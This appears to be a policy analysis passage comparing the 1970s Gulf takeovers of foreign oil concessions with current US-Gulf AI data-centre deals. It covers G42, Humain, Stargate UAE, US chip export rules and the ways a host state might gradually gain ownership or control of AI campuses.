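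Taking over the oil sector may carry a political risk. In *Petro-friends*, Lee (2021) finds that foreign ownership of the sector improves a leader's chances of staying in power, and links it to foreign military intervention. A ruler who depends on American protection might therefore be safer with American companies in the country. This probably mattered to the Gulf monarchies, which kept close ties with the companies even as they bought them out.

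### Which explanation fits the Gulf?

Imitation best explains why the Gulf takeovers began in 1972. Yamani had proposed participation in 1968, when oil was cheap, and the companies had refused to discuss it seriously. By October 1972 prices had risen only moderately and few Saudis were managers. But Algeria, Libya and Iraq had taken over Western oil operations in the previous two years, and none of them had suffered as Iran did. Yamani cited these examples in his warnings to the companies, so the evidence for imitation is more than a statistical pattern. In a talk at Johns Hopkins summarized by ISEP, Mahdavi later said that leaders nationalize "when they see others getting better deals". This fairly describes how the Gulf states moved from 25 to 60 percent ownership.

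The governments moved so quickly because of the price of oil. During 1973 the market price overtook the posted price on which the companies paid tax, so the companies kept more of the increase. This is close to the case in the third row of the table, where the state's income lags behind a rising price. The governments responded by setting the posted price themselves in October 1973, and then by raising their ownership shares.

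Politics seems to explain the last step, to full ownership, better than price or profit does. Under the tax terms of late 1974, the states were already receiving about 95 percent of the profit from the companies' own oil, so a takeover could add very little. Kuwait took the companies' remaining 40 percent anyway, while Abu Dhabi let its partners keep theirs. Kuwait's Assembly had been demanding more since 1973, and Abu Dhabi had no comparable parliament.

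In Kuwait, as in Iran in 1951, elected politicians wanted to go further toward nationalization than the government did. This is the reverse of the usual statistical finding that checks on a ruler protect foreign investors. Weak institutions cannot explain the timing either, since the Gulf monarchies already had few checks on their rulers in the 1950s and 1960s, when they left the companies in place.

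A host's skill at running the business affected how it took over more than when. The inequality is based on the host running the business alone after a takeover, but the Gulf states hired the companies to keep running it. For a reported fee of about 2 percent of the 1975 price, Saudi Arabia could keep nearly all the value of its oil, a q of about 0.98. This arrangement depended on the companies' cooperation, so the kingdom had good reason to buy their shares by agreement. If it had seized the shares, it might have lost both the engineers and the buyers.

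### Why manufacturing was different

Oil and copper suit Vernon's theory because the deposit cannot move and extraction methods change fairly slowly. Kobrin's 1987 study tested whether companies also lost bargaining power over time in manufacturing, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 developing countries. Kobrin used the parent company's share of each subsidiary as the main sign of who had won the bargaining, and compared it with each side's resources. These included the company's research spending, how closely its factories in different countries depended on one another, and the size of the host's market.

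Bargaining power helped explain ownership, but Kobrin found no inherent tendency for it to shift to the host country. A foreign company could lose bargaining power where technology was mature and its subsidiary worked largely on its own. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across several countries, the company lost bargaining power very slowly, and its position could even improve.

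The reason may be where companies did their research. In 1982 American companies spent $37.6 billion on research by or for their US parent firms, and $260 million on research by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries. Less than 1 percent of the work on the next product took place where a host government or its engineers could learn from it. A government that seized a computer factory would get the current model and the skill to assemble it, but would have no newer model to sell a few years later.

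The study compares many subsidiaries at a single point in time and does not follow individual bargains over time, so its conclusions about speed are partly inference. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, but adjusting for this changed the main results only slightly. Ownership is also an imperfect measure, because a company may accept a local partner for its own reasons.

### IBM, Amazon and TikTok

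Governments have also forced changes of ownership in computing, usually by controlling access to their domestic markets. In India, China and the United States, this control let the government change who owned a business but gave it less power over the technology behind it.

IBM supplied most of India's computers in the 1960s. Many were older models that it had reconditioned and leased to Indian customers. A 1973 foreign exchange law required most foreign companies to reduce their holdings in Indian businesses to 40 percent. IBM's policy was to own its subsidiaries outright, partly to protect its technology and its control over worldwide production. It offered to bring Indian shareholders into part of its operation if it could keep full ownership of the rest. India refused. IBM announced in 1977 that it would leave, and had closed its business there by June 1978.

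India coped with IBM's departure better than an oil-producing state in the 1950s would have coped with the loss of an oil company. The state-owned Computer Maintenance Corporation serviced the IBM machines that customers kept, with help from former IBM engineers. Other foreign suppliers accepted the rules. Britain's ICL reduced its holding to 40 percent, and the American firm Burroughs formed a joint venture with the Tata group. Smaller, cheaper computers were also making IBM's large ones easier to do without.

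But India did not acquire IBM's business in any lasting sense. It could keep existing machines running, but new designs still came from abroad. IBM lost a fairly small market and little equipment, so leaving did it less harm than giving up a principle that other governments might also have challenged. IBM returned in 1992 through an equal partnership with Tata, after India had begun to open its economy.

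China got Amazon to transfer equipment without driving it out. Chinese rules prevent foreign firms from owning or operating certain technology used to provide cloud services, so Amazon offered its services in Beijing through a local operator, Beijing Sinnet Technology. In November 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy some of the physical assets of Amazon's Beijing operation for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Amazon said it was complying with Chinese law and still owned the intellectual property behind its services.

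Sinnet now runs the Beijing service and signs the contracts with customers, while Amazon still supplies the technology. In the Gulf, the state acquired the oil and the company remained as operator, whereas Sinnet became both owner and operator. China had large cloud companies of its own, including Alibaba, so it risked little if Amazon refused. China's rules applied from the time Amazon entered the market, and Amazon had not won generous terms that the government later withdrew. This makes the sale a weaker example of an obsolescing bargain than IBM's exit from India.

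The usual roles were reversed in the TikTok case, where the host government was American and the foreign owner, ByteDance, was Chinese. In April 2024 the United States passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Congress was concerned that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while the parties negotiated.

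They completed the restructuring on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture became responsible for Americans' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees.

| Owner | Share of the US joint venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor | 15% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
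| Other investors, including some existing ByteDance shareholders | 35.1% |

Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's US business at about $14 billion in September 2025, far below many outside estimates. ByteDance had little choice about selling, but it kept valuable parts of the operation. Its own companies continued to manage advertising and online shopping in the United States. It also licensed the algorithm to the joint venture, which was to retrain it on American users' data and keep it on Oracle's systems.

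After China added recommendation algorithms to its export controls in 2020, ByteDance could not transfer the technology without government approval. American law could force the sale of the business, but the buyers still needed Beijing's permission to use the software that made it valuable. The United States had enough engineers to run a video app, so a lack of skill does not explain why ByteDance kept so much.

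## Who owns and who controls the Gulf AI campuses?

When the Gulf states bought into the oil concessions, they acquired wells, pipelines and processing plants that foreign companies had built and owned. In most of the AI campus deals so far, by contrast, a company linked to the host state already owns the buildings, while American firms supply the chips and usually run the computing. The host state therefore has only control of the computing left to take over.

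The exact division of ownership and control varies. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four deals using public documents and press reports. Since it appeared in October 2025, the United States has changed its export rules for the Emirates, and Iranian attacks have forced a rethink of the largest site.

Two companies represent the host states. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, the state's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which launched in 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Aramco has a 49 percent stake in Humain, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the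 Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a blog post by the company Nexithon Technologies.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to move important parts of its infrastructure there. Microsoft operates Azure in data centers that G42 owns and leases to it.

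An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governs the arrangement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, though both governments helped negotiate it. It requires the companies to follow US export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter.

The companies have not released the text of the agreement. Press reports cited by Chavez describe identity checks to keep out Chinese customers, financial penalties, and arbitration in London, which gives Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the most advanced chips and the model weights from the rest of the data center.

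In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates, with limits on who could use them. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 seems to cover only systems that Microsoft operates. G42 can run projects outside it, including some that use Microsoft's technology.

G42 has made concessions beyond the contract. It removed equipment from China's Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. In February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

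### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity. The computing would be reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, and these companies could serve them from the campus.

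Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of this campus. The Emirates provide the land, and G42 reportedly owns and pays for the project. G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, is building it. OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms expect to supply and run the models, software and cloud services. Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are also partners. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion, about twice Chavez's earlier estimate.

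American companies will both use the computing and sell it to others, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* points out. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. This is compatible with reserving the computing for American and approved providers if the Emirati users buy it from one of them.

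The project falls under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework between the two governments. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent of Microsoft's contract with G42, and details of how the partners would govern daily operations were still pending.

### Amazon and Humain

In May 2025 Amazon and Humain said they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a group of data centers in Saudi Arabia for training and running AI models. Amazon would run the cloud on its own servers, and Humain would use it to build and run Saudi language models. The companies did not disclose how they would split the investment or who would own the buildings, so this deal may not fit the usual pattern of host ownership.

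Amazon had separately planned to spend $5.3 billion on a general cloud region in Saudi Arabia, due to open in 2026. In August, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that an Amazon cloud project there was ready to launch that year. This was probably the general region. It is unclear how far the AI Zone has progressed.

### Nvidia and Humain

Humain has the most control in its agreement with Nvidia, also announced in May 2025. It would own and operate a network of data centers, buying the chips and some of the software from Nvidia. The first order was for 18,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips, to start a planned 500-megawatt cluster. Saudi officials described the cluster as a sovereign asset for training national AI models.

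Much of Humain's capacity is nevertheless going to American customers. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain. In October 2026, Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Aramco's former owners likewise remained the main buyers of Saudi oil after the takeover.

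Chavez found no security agreement covering either of Humain's deals and no framework between the US and Saudi governments. Such a framework may exist now. In November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said that Nvidia's deals with both G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

### The four deals layer by layer

The table below brings Chavez's comparison up to December 2026. "Undisclosed" means Chavez found no public information and later reports do not provide any. "Unclear" means the public accounts are incomplete.

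| Layer | Microsoft and G42 | Stargate UAE | Amazon and Humain | Nvidia and Humain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Unclear | The Emirates | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| Power | Unclear | Nuclear, solar and gas; ownership unclear | Unclear | State loan to Humain for grid connections |
| Building | G42 | G42 | Undisclosed | Humain |
| Chips | Unclear; US approval was for a Microsoft-run site | Unclear; G42 funds the project | Amazon | Humain |
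| Cloud operator | Microsoft | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected) | Amazon | Humain |
| Models | Microsoft's AI services; G42's own applications | OpenAI and others (expected) | Humain | Humain |
| Permitted users | G42 and screened customers; no Chinese entities | US cloud companies and approved providers | Unclear | Saudi government, industry and universities; US customers |
| Governing agreement | Contract between the companies | US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership | None disclosed by October 2025 | None disclosed by October 2025; possibly one between governments since |
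| US permission for chips | Microsoft needs no licence | Listed US firms need no licence; G42 needs none until April 2027 | Individual licences | Up to 35,000 chips licensed in November 2025 |

Under an oil concession, one company controlled nearly all of these layers, so a Gulf state that bought shares in the company acquired a stake in all the layers it controlled. At Stargate UAE, the host's company owns the building from the start but depends on several foreign companies to make it useful.

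How much a host gains by owning the building depends on what the other layers cost. Figures from three Saudi projects give a rough idea of those costs. Two are state loans that Humain signed in November 2026, as reported by Nexithon Technologies. The third is the estimated cost of building a data center in Riyadh, from MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

| Layer | Reported sum | Capacity | Sum per megawatt |
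|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Up to $373 million loan | Up to 1,000 MW | $0.4 million |
| Building | About $1 billion contract | 100 MW | $10 million |
| Chips | Up to $293 million loan | About 25 MW | $11.7 million |

A loan may cover only part of the cost, so the grid and the chips could cost more than this. On these figures, the building and its power connection make up less than half of a campus's value. If Stargate UAE's $30 billion includes chips and its buildings cost as much as the one in Riyadh, the buildings account for about a third of the total.

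Nexithon Technologies interprets the large grid loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler reason may be that Humain can build substations without asking the US government for access to the advanced chips they would power.

### How many chips has the United States allowed?

Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them for its own systems, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, for their data centers in the Emirates. The expected conditions included a ban on Chinese technology and staff, records of how the chips were used, and a right for American officials to inspect the sites.

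The first approval came on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and Humain. Reports do not make clear whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered at most 6 percent of that plan.

Humain's October 2026 expansion involves about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts, just over half of the first 200-megawatt stage of Stargate UAE. The full 500,000 chips a year would add about 1.6 gigawatts of demand annually, which would fill the planned 5-gigawatt campus in a little over three years. These figures are approximate because newer chips use different amounts of power.

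In July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for many buyers in the Emirates. The rule, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats them as follows:

| Buyer in the Emirates | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
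| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor | Licence needed, but the US intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless the US approves them by name |

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the change to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The rule sets no annual limit and does not mention the split between G42 and American companies, so it is unclear whether the earlier plan still applies. Other export restrictions remain in place, and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that a listed company can still need a licence because of how it intends to use the chips or who will use them.

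G42 and Core42 have only a temporary exemption, and they must apply to keep it if they do not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms to protect its access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Such a sale would reverse the pattern of the 1970s, when American companies sold their shares to Gulf states so that they could keep buying oil. It would also bring the data centers that G42 owns under American control.

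The July rule does not apply to Saudi Arabia, where Humain still depends on individual licences. Humain plans to install the first chips of its October expansion in the last quarter of 2026 and to add Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The licence reported in November 2025 was for GB300s, so the Vera Rubin systems would presumably need another licence.

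The public figures for both countries describe chips that companies have ordered or may import. How many have arrived is unclear.

### What has been built?

Khazna has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before a data center opens, and Khazna is preparing to start the next phase. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion on 8 December and said Khazna would soon deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman.

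The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the 2025 plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has also been attacked.

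Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the Emirates were revising it. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defenses, underground construction and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains in the north. The first phase would continue at its current site, with added protection.

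Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. If the redesign goes ahead, the American operators will depend on the Emirati state for protection from missiles as well as for land.

Saudi projects are at an earlier stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October they signed a preliminary agreement for the site with the cloud company Nebius, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026). Humain was also seeking a builder for its 100-megawatt Riyadh site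 that month.

The kingdom's targets are much larger. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) covers early work on a 6-gigawatt Humain campus, which would exceed the capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi plan. Chavez cites a projection of 6.6 gigawatts of Saudi AI capacity alongside Humain's goals for 2030. Semafor reported a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034.

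### Gulf stakes in American AI companies

The Gulf states also own shares in the American companies that develop the models. MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Investors backed by Abu Dhabi and Qatar joined xAI's $20 billion funding round. In return for access to American chips, the Emirates agreed to invest in the data centers that OpenAI and its partners are building in the United States.

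These investments bring a share of the profits, but they do not necessarily bring control. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and a separate trust would elect most of the directors, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. No outside investor could outvote the founders on general shareholder matters, however many shares it bought.

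An AI company might still listen to an investor whose money it needs. Chavez warns that Gulf financing could pull American AI companies toward Saudi and Emirati priorities, or lead them to take positions on human rights and governance that they would otherwise avoid. This influence could vary with a company's finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. An investor would have little leverage over a company with that much cash, but more if the company had to raise money again to meet its commitments.

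The US government can also make a Gulf investor unwelcome. In 2021 an affiliate of G42 bought 1 percent of Cerebras, a California chipmaker, for $40 million, and G42 later became its largest customer. Cerebras's ties to G42 then delayed its plans to go public. By December 2025, when Cerebras was preparing to try again, it no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). G42's stake was far smaller than the one Britain had made Kuwait reduce in BP, but G42 was also Cerebras's main customer, which gave American regulators another reason for concern.

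## What would a gradual takeover of an AI campus consist of?

A quarter share of a Gulf oil concession came with a quarter of the oil and a role in management. A similar agreement for an AI campus would have to cover the chips, computing time, software and choice of customers separately. No Gulf government or American operator has announced a plan for such a transfer, so the version below is an inference from the oil agreements, recent data center contracts and US export rules.

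### The oil terms in computing

| Oil term | Computing equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of output | Reserved share of computing time | Nobody can store unused time |
| Buy-back | Operator rents the host's share | Rents tend to fall as newer chips arrive |
| Seat in management | Say over customers and workloads | Operator's software controls access |
| Purchase at book value | Purchase of installed chips | Chips really do lose value quickly |
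| Tax on the posted price | Tax on the operator's profit | Hosts keep taxes low to attract operators |
| Free transfer when the concession ends | End of the operator's right to use the land | Chips would be obsolete by then |
| Service contract | Foreign firm runs systems the host owns | Firm may also own the software |

The natural unit for the host's share is the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. A campus with 100,000 chips produces 876 million chip-hours a year, so a quarter share is 219 million. The host could take these as 25,000 chips all year or as all 100,000 chips for three months. Only the second arrangement would let it train a model that needs 100,000 chips working together, so the contract would have to specify how the host receives its share as well as the percentage. Under the 1972 agreement, a partner could also take less oil than its share, and the rest kept its value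 in the ground, whereas unused chip-hours can't be saved for later.

In 1973 the oil companies could buy back up to 90 percent of the state's oil. On the same terms, a host with 25,000 chips could rent up to 22,500 to the American operator and keep the rest. The operator would want the computing time it had already promised to customers, and the host, with few customers of its own, would want the rent.

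Gulf companies already rent capacity to American firms. In September 2025 Semafor reported that G42 was negotiating with Google, Microsoft and others to take computing capacity at the Abu Dhabi campus. Humain has an American customer for most of its latest expansion. But the oil companies had to buy some of the state's crude if it could not find other buyers, and no AI deal is publicly known to give the host similar protection.

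A campus partner would want a vote on matters such as spending and senior staff, as the oil partners had, and also a say in which customers the operator accepts and whose work goes first when chips are short. Hajjaji (2025) writes in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* that state investors in the region may already obtain consent rights over key operating decisions. But a vote would not give the host the technical means to enforce its decisions. Stevens observed that a partner could control a joint oil venture without a majority of the shares if it knew the technology or supplied something essential. An American cloud operator does both, so it could control a campus without a majority too.

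The Gulf states' heavy taxes on oil have no close parallel for AI campuses so far. By late 1974 these states taxed oil profits at 85 percent, so they had little to gain from buying the companies' last shares. The Emirates' corporate tax is 9 percent, and Saudi Arabia offers a thirty-year exemption to companies that put their regional headquarters there. With taxes this low, the host of a profitable campus could gain a good deal from either a higher tax or a larger share. A higher tax would be simpler, but it might drive the next investor to a neighboring state.

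### A possible order of events

The host controls the land, the power supply and local employment law. Each step in the table below also needs somebody else's consent.

| Step | Who must consent | Public sign |
|---|---|---|
| Larger host quota of new chips | US government | Licence or rule naming a host company |
| Title to existing chips | Operator; US government unless the new user is already approved | Asset sale in company accounts |
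| Joint operation | Operator; US government if licences restrict who may have access | Joint operating company; local staff in senior technical posts |
| Local operator | Operator, for its software; US government unless the new operator is already approved | Local company's name on customer contracts |
| American firm as contractor or tenant | Both companies; US government for continued chip supplies | Service agreement with a fee, or a lease |

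Gulf companies have made the most progress toward a larger chip quota. In October 2025 the United States approved chips for American companies in the Emirates but not for G42, which responded that it could safely own them, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 and Humain received approvals the next month. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* suggests by its wording that each could buy up to 35,000 chips, rather than the two sharing that number. G42's access grew in July 2026, when it gained its temporary exemption from licences, but that access could shrink again in April 2027.

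The host would need the operator to sell it the chips already installed. It might also need American permission, because the July rule covers transfers within the Emirates as well as imports. The Federal Register text approves Emirati government agencies but excludes state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors, unless they are on the approved list. A ministry could probably buy Microsoft's chips and hire Microsoft, which is on the list, to keep running them, but it would need permission to hand them to an unlisted Emirati firm. The Commerce Department has thirty days to decide on a request to join the list.

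The operator's local company may not own any chips. Hajjaji reports that American investors sometimes buy the chips through a parent company in the United States, to keep control over compliance with export rules. A host that bought half of the local company would then get half of its contracts and other equipment, but none of the chips. In the oil agreements, by contrast, the state's share explicitly included the production facilities.

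Under joint operation, host employees would help run the systems and decide how to divide the computing time. The host can press for this by itself, since Saudi and Emirati employment rules already require companies to hire nationals for a growning number of technical and managerial jobs, with penalties that can include fines and suspended business licences. But if a US licence restricts who may access the chips, a local law requiring the operator to employ local managers would not entitle it to give them access.

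A local operator would sign the contracts with customers and run the service using software licensed from the American firm, as Amazon's Chinese partner does. Chavez describes related arrangements in Europe, made in response to demands for more local control. Microsoft is involved in the French cloud company Bleu, and Google works with Germany's T-Systems.

The United States might agree to a local operator in return for closer monitoring. According to The Next Web, G42's monitoring system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's chips in breach of export rules. But G42 may not have finished the system in February 2026. In an April statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it.

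In the last step, the American firm would run the host's systems for a fee, as Aramco's former owners did, or rent capacity. Some deals begin near this point. Humain is due to own and operate its Nvidia systems from the start, and Microsoft already rents its data centers in the Emirates from G42. The sequence could also go in reverse, if G42 sold a majority stake to American companies or set up a new company in the United States to keep its access to chips.

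### How many chips make a majority?

The preliminary allocation for the Emirates shows how slowly a host builds up a share of all the chips in the country when it receives only a share of the new ones. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* reports that the agreement was to run from 2025 to at least 2027 and possibly to 2030. At 500,000 chips a year, the country would receive 1.5 million in three years. The host's company would hold 300,000 of them, its 20 percent share, and American companies would hold the other 1.2 million.

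Suppose the host wanted 51 percent of all the chips after six years. It would need 1.53 million of 3 million. It already has 300,000, so it would have to receive 1.23 million of the next 1.5 million, or 82 percent, if nobody retired any chips in the meantime. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Host's share of all chips after six years | Chips it needs from the next 1.5 million | Share of new deliveries |
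|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300,000 | 20% |
| 25% | 450,000 | 30% |
| 40% | 900,000 | 60% |
| 51% | 1,230,000 | 82% |
| 60% | 1,500,000 | 100% |

Even if the host received every new chip for three years, its share would reach only 60 percent, the share of their oil that the Gulf states took in 1974. A quota of new chips is therefore a weak route to control. It resembles the offer Yamani refused in 1972, a share in future developments alone.

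The host could move faster by buying chips already installed. A 51 percent share of the first 1.5 million chips is 765,000, so the host would have to acquire 465,000 from the American companies, or nearly two-fifths of their holding. Humain's recent chip loan implies a price of about $36,000 per chip, if the loan covers the full cost. At that price, 465,000 new chips would cost about $17 billion. If the companies had received their chips evenly over the three years and were writing them off over five, the net book value of those 465,000 would be about $12 billion.

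The inflation adjustment in the 1972 formula raised the price. A similar adjustment for chips would lower it, because the cost of replacing a given amount of computing power usually falls. The host would pay less than book value, but it would also be buying older equipment.

Counting chips also treats old and new ones as equal. The plan reported in May 2025 would have let G42 buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). If that meant 300,000 new chips, each would count as three to five H100s. If each chip delivered in the second three years did twice the work of an earlier one, the host would need about two-thirds of the new deliveries, rather than 82 percent, to hold 51 percent of the computing power. It would need only 51 percent of the new chips if the companies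 had scrapped all the earlier ones by then.

These totals are planned, and known approvals are far smaller. G42's November 2025 licence covered about four months' supply at its planned rate of 100,000 chips a year.

### Growth that nobody reviews

A host could also gain control without any agreed schedule. Chavez uses "drift" to mean the gradual movement of a licensed site away from American safeguards, until the United States no longer has meaningful oversight of it. In his example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, so none leads officials to review the whole site again, and after several rounds they have never assessed the site as it now exists.

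If the operator added 5,000 chips every three months, the site would double in size in five years, though no single addition would exceed 5 percent of its capacity. Chavez recommends that the rules account for cumulative growth. If the limit were 25 percent growth since the last full review, for example, the fifth addition would trigger another review.

The 1972 oil agreement also divided a large change into small steps, but it did so openly, in a schedule signed by the companies that would lose their majority. Drift at a campus has no schedule, and the US government may not know that it is losing control. Under the agreement, an oil state's ownership share could rise while Aramco ran the fields as before, but a campus can drift even if its owner and operator stay the same.

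The gradual change in Aminoil's concession is a closer parallel, but Aminoil knew about each new demand and objected to many. A published schedule did not protect the larger companies either, since the Gulf states raised their stakes from 25 to 60 percent in one step. A limit on cumulative growth would catch a long series of small additions, but it would not prevent a sudden demand for a majority stake.

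Under the July 2026 rule, an approved company in the Emirates can expand without a new licence. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which will force at least one review, but the approvals for American companies have no expiry date. Chavez had suggested another safeguard, an existing US program that approves individual data centers in exchange for audits, inspections and reports on how they are used. He found no Gulf site in the program in October 2025 and proposed that the United States consider making it compulsory for large projects.

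### Which terms would last?

Fixed prices would probably be the first terms to be dropped. In January 1973 Saudi Arabia agreed to sell bridging crude back to the companies at about $2.05 a barrel. Stevens reports that by May it had sold the rest of that year's participation crude to other buyers for an average of 50 cents more. In August the two sides raised the buy-back price to $2.39. By late 1974 Abu Dhabi was agreeing prices one quarter at a time, according to The Press.

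The pricing method that Aramco adopted in 1987 lasted more than two decades because it followed the prices of other crudes. A campus contract could similarly tie the rent for a chip-hour to what other data centers charge for similar chips. With a fixed rent, the American firm would be the party more likely to demand a change, because it would overpay as the chips aged.

Promises to buy or supply a set volume are not much safer. Kuwait cut its former partners' supplies when oil was scarce, and Aramco's former owners bought less when oil was plentiful. An American firm that agreed to rent most of a host's chips for ten years might want to end the deal early if computing became cheap, and the host might want the chips back if they became scarce.

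A timetable for ownership would last only while neighboring states had similar terms. Abu Dhabi could point to Saudi Arabia's Humain, which is due to own and run its systems, and Saudi Arabia could point to the Emirates' easier access to chips. Either comparison might lead a state to reopen its agreement, as Libya's terms did in 1973. A general promise never to change the terms would offer little protection, since the Aminoil tribunal refused to interpret one as a sixty-year ban on nationalization. Arbitrators would be more likely to uphold an explicit promise not to take over a campus for, say, eight years.

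Foreign oil companies kept their roles longest where they still provided something the host wanted, such as investment in Abu Dhabi and technical advice in Kuwait. The closest equivalents for an AI company would be holding a minority share and paying for part of each new generation of chips, or working under a service contract that the host can renew every few years.

An arbitration clause is useful only if the host accepts the result, as Kuwait did and Libya did not. Hajjaji advises investors to have the state waive any sovereign immunity (protection from foreign courts) that applies. He notes that many hold arbitrations in the financial centers of Abu Dhabi or Dubai, which use English common law and have their own courts.

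An AI contract also has to cover the possibility that a third party stops the supply of equipment, and the oil agreements offer little guidance on this. Contracts for chips increasingly excuse a supplier when an export licence is late, but the same problem affects the rest of the campus. If G42 lost its approval in April 2027 with a hall ready for chips it could no longer import, the contract would have to specify whether an American tenant still owed rent for the hall and whether the tenant could fill it with its own chips.

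## Could a Gulf state run an AI campus without American companies?

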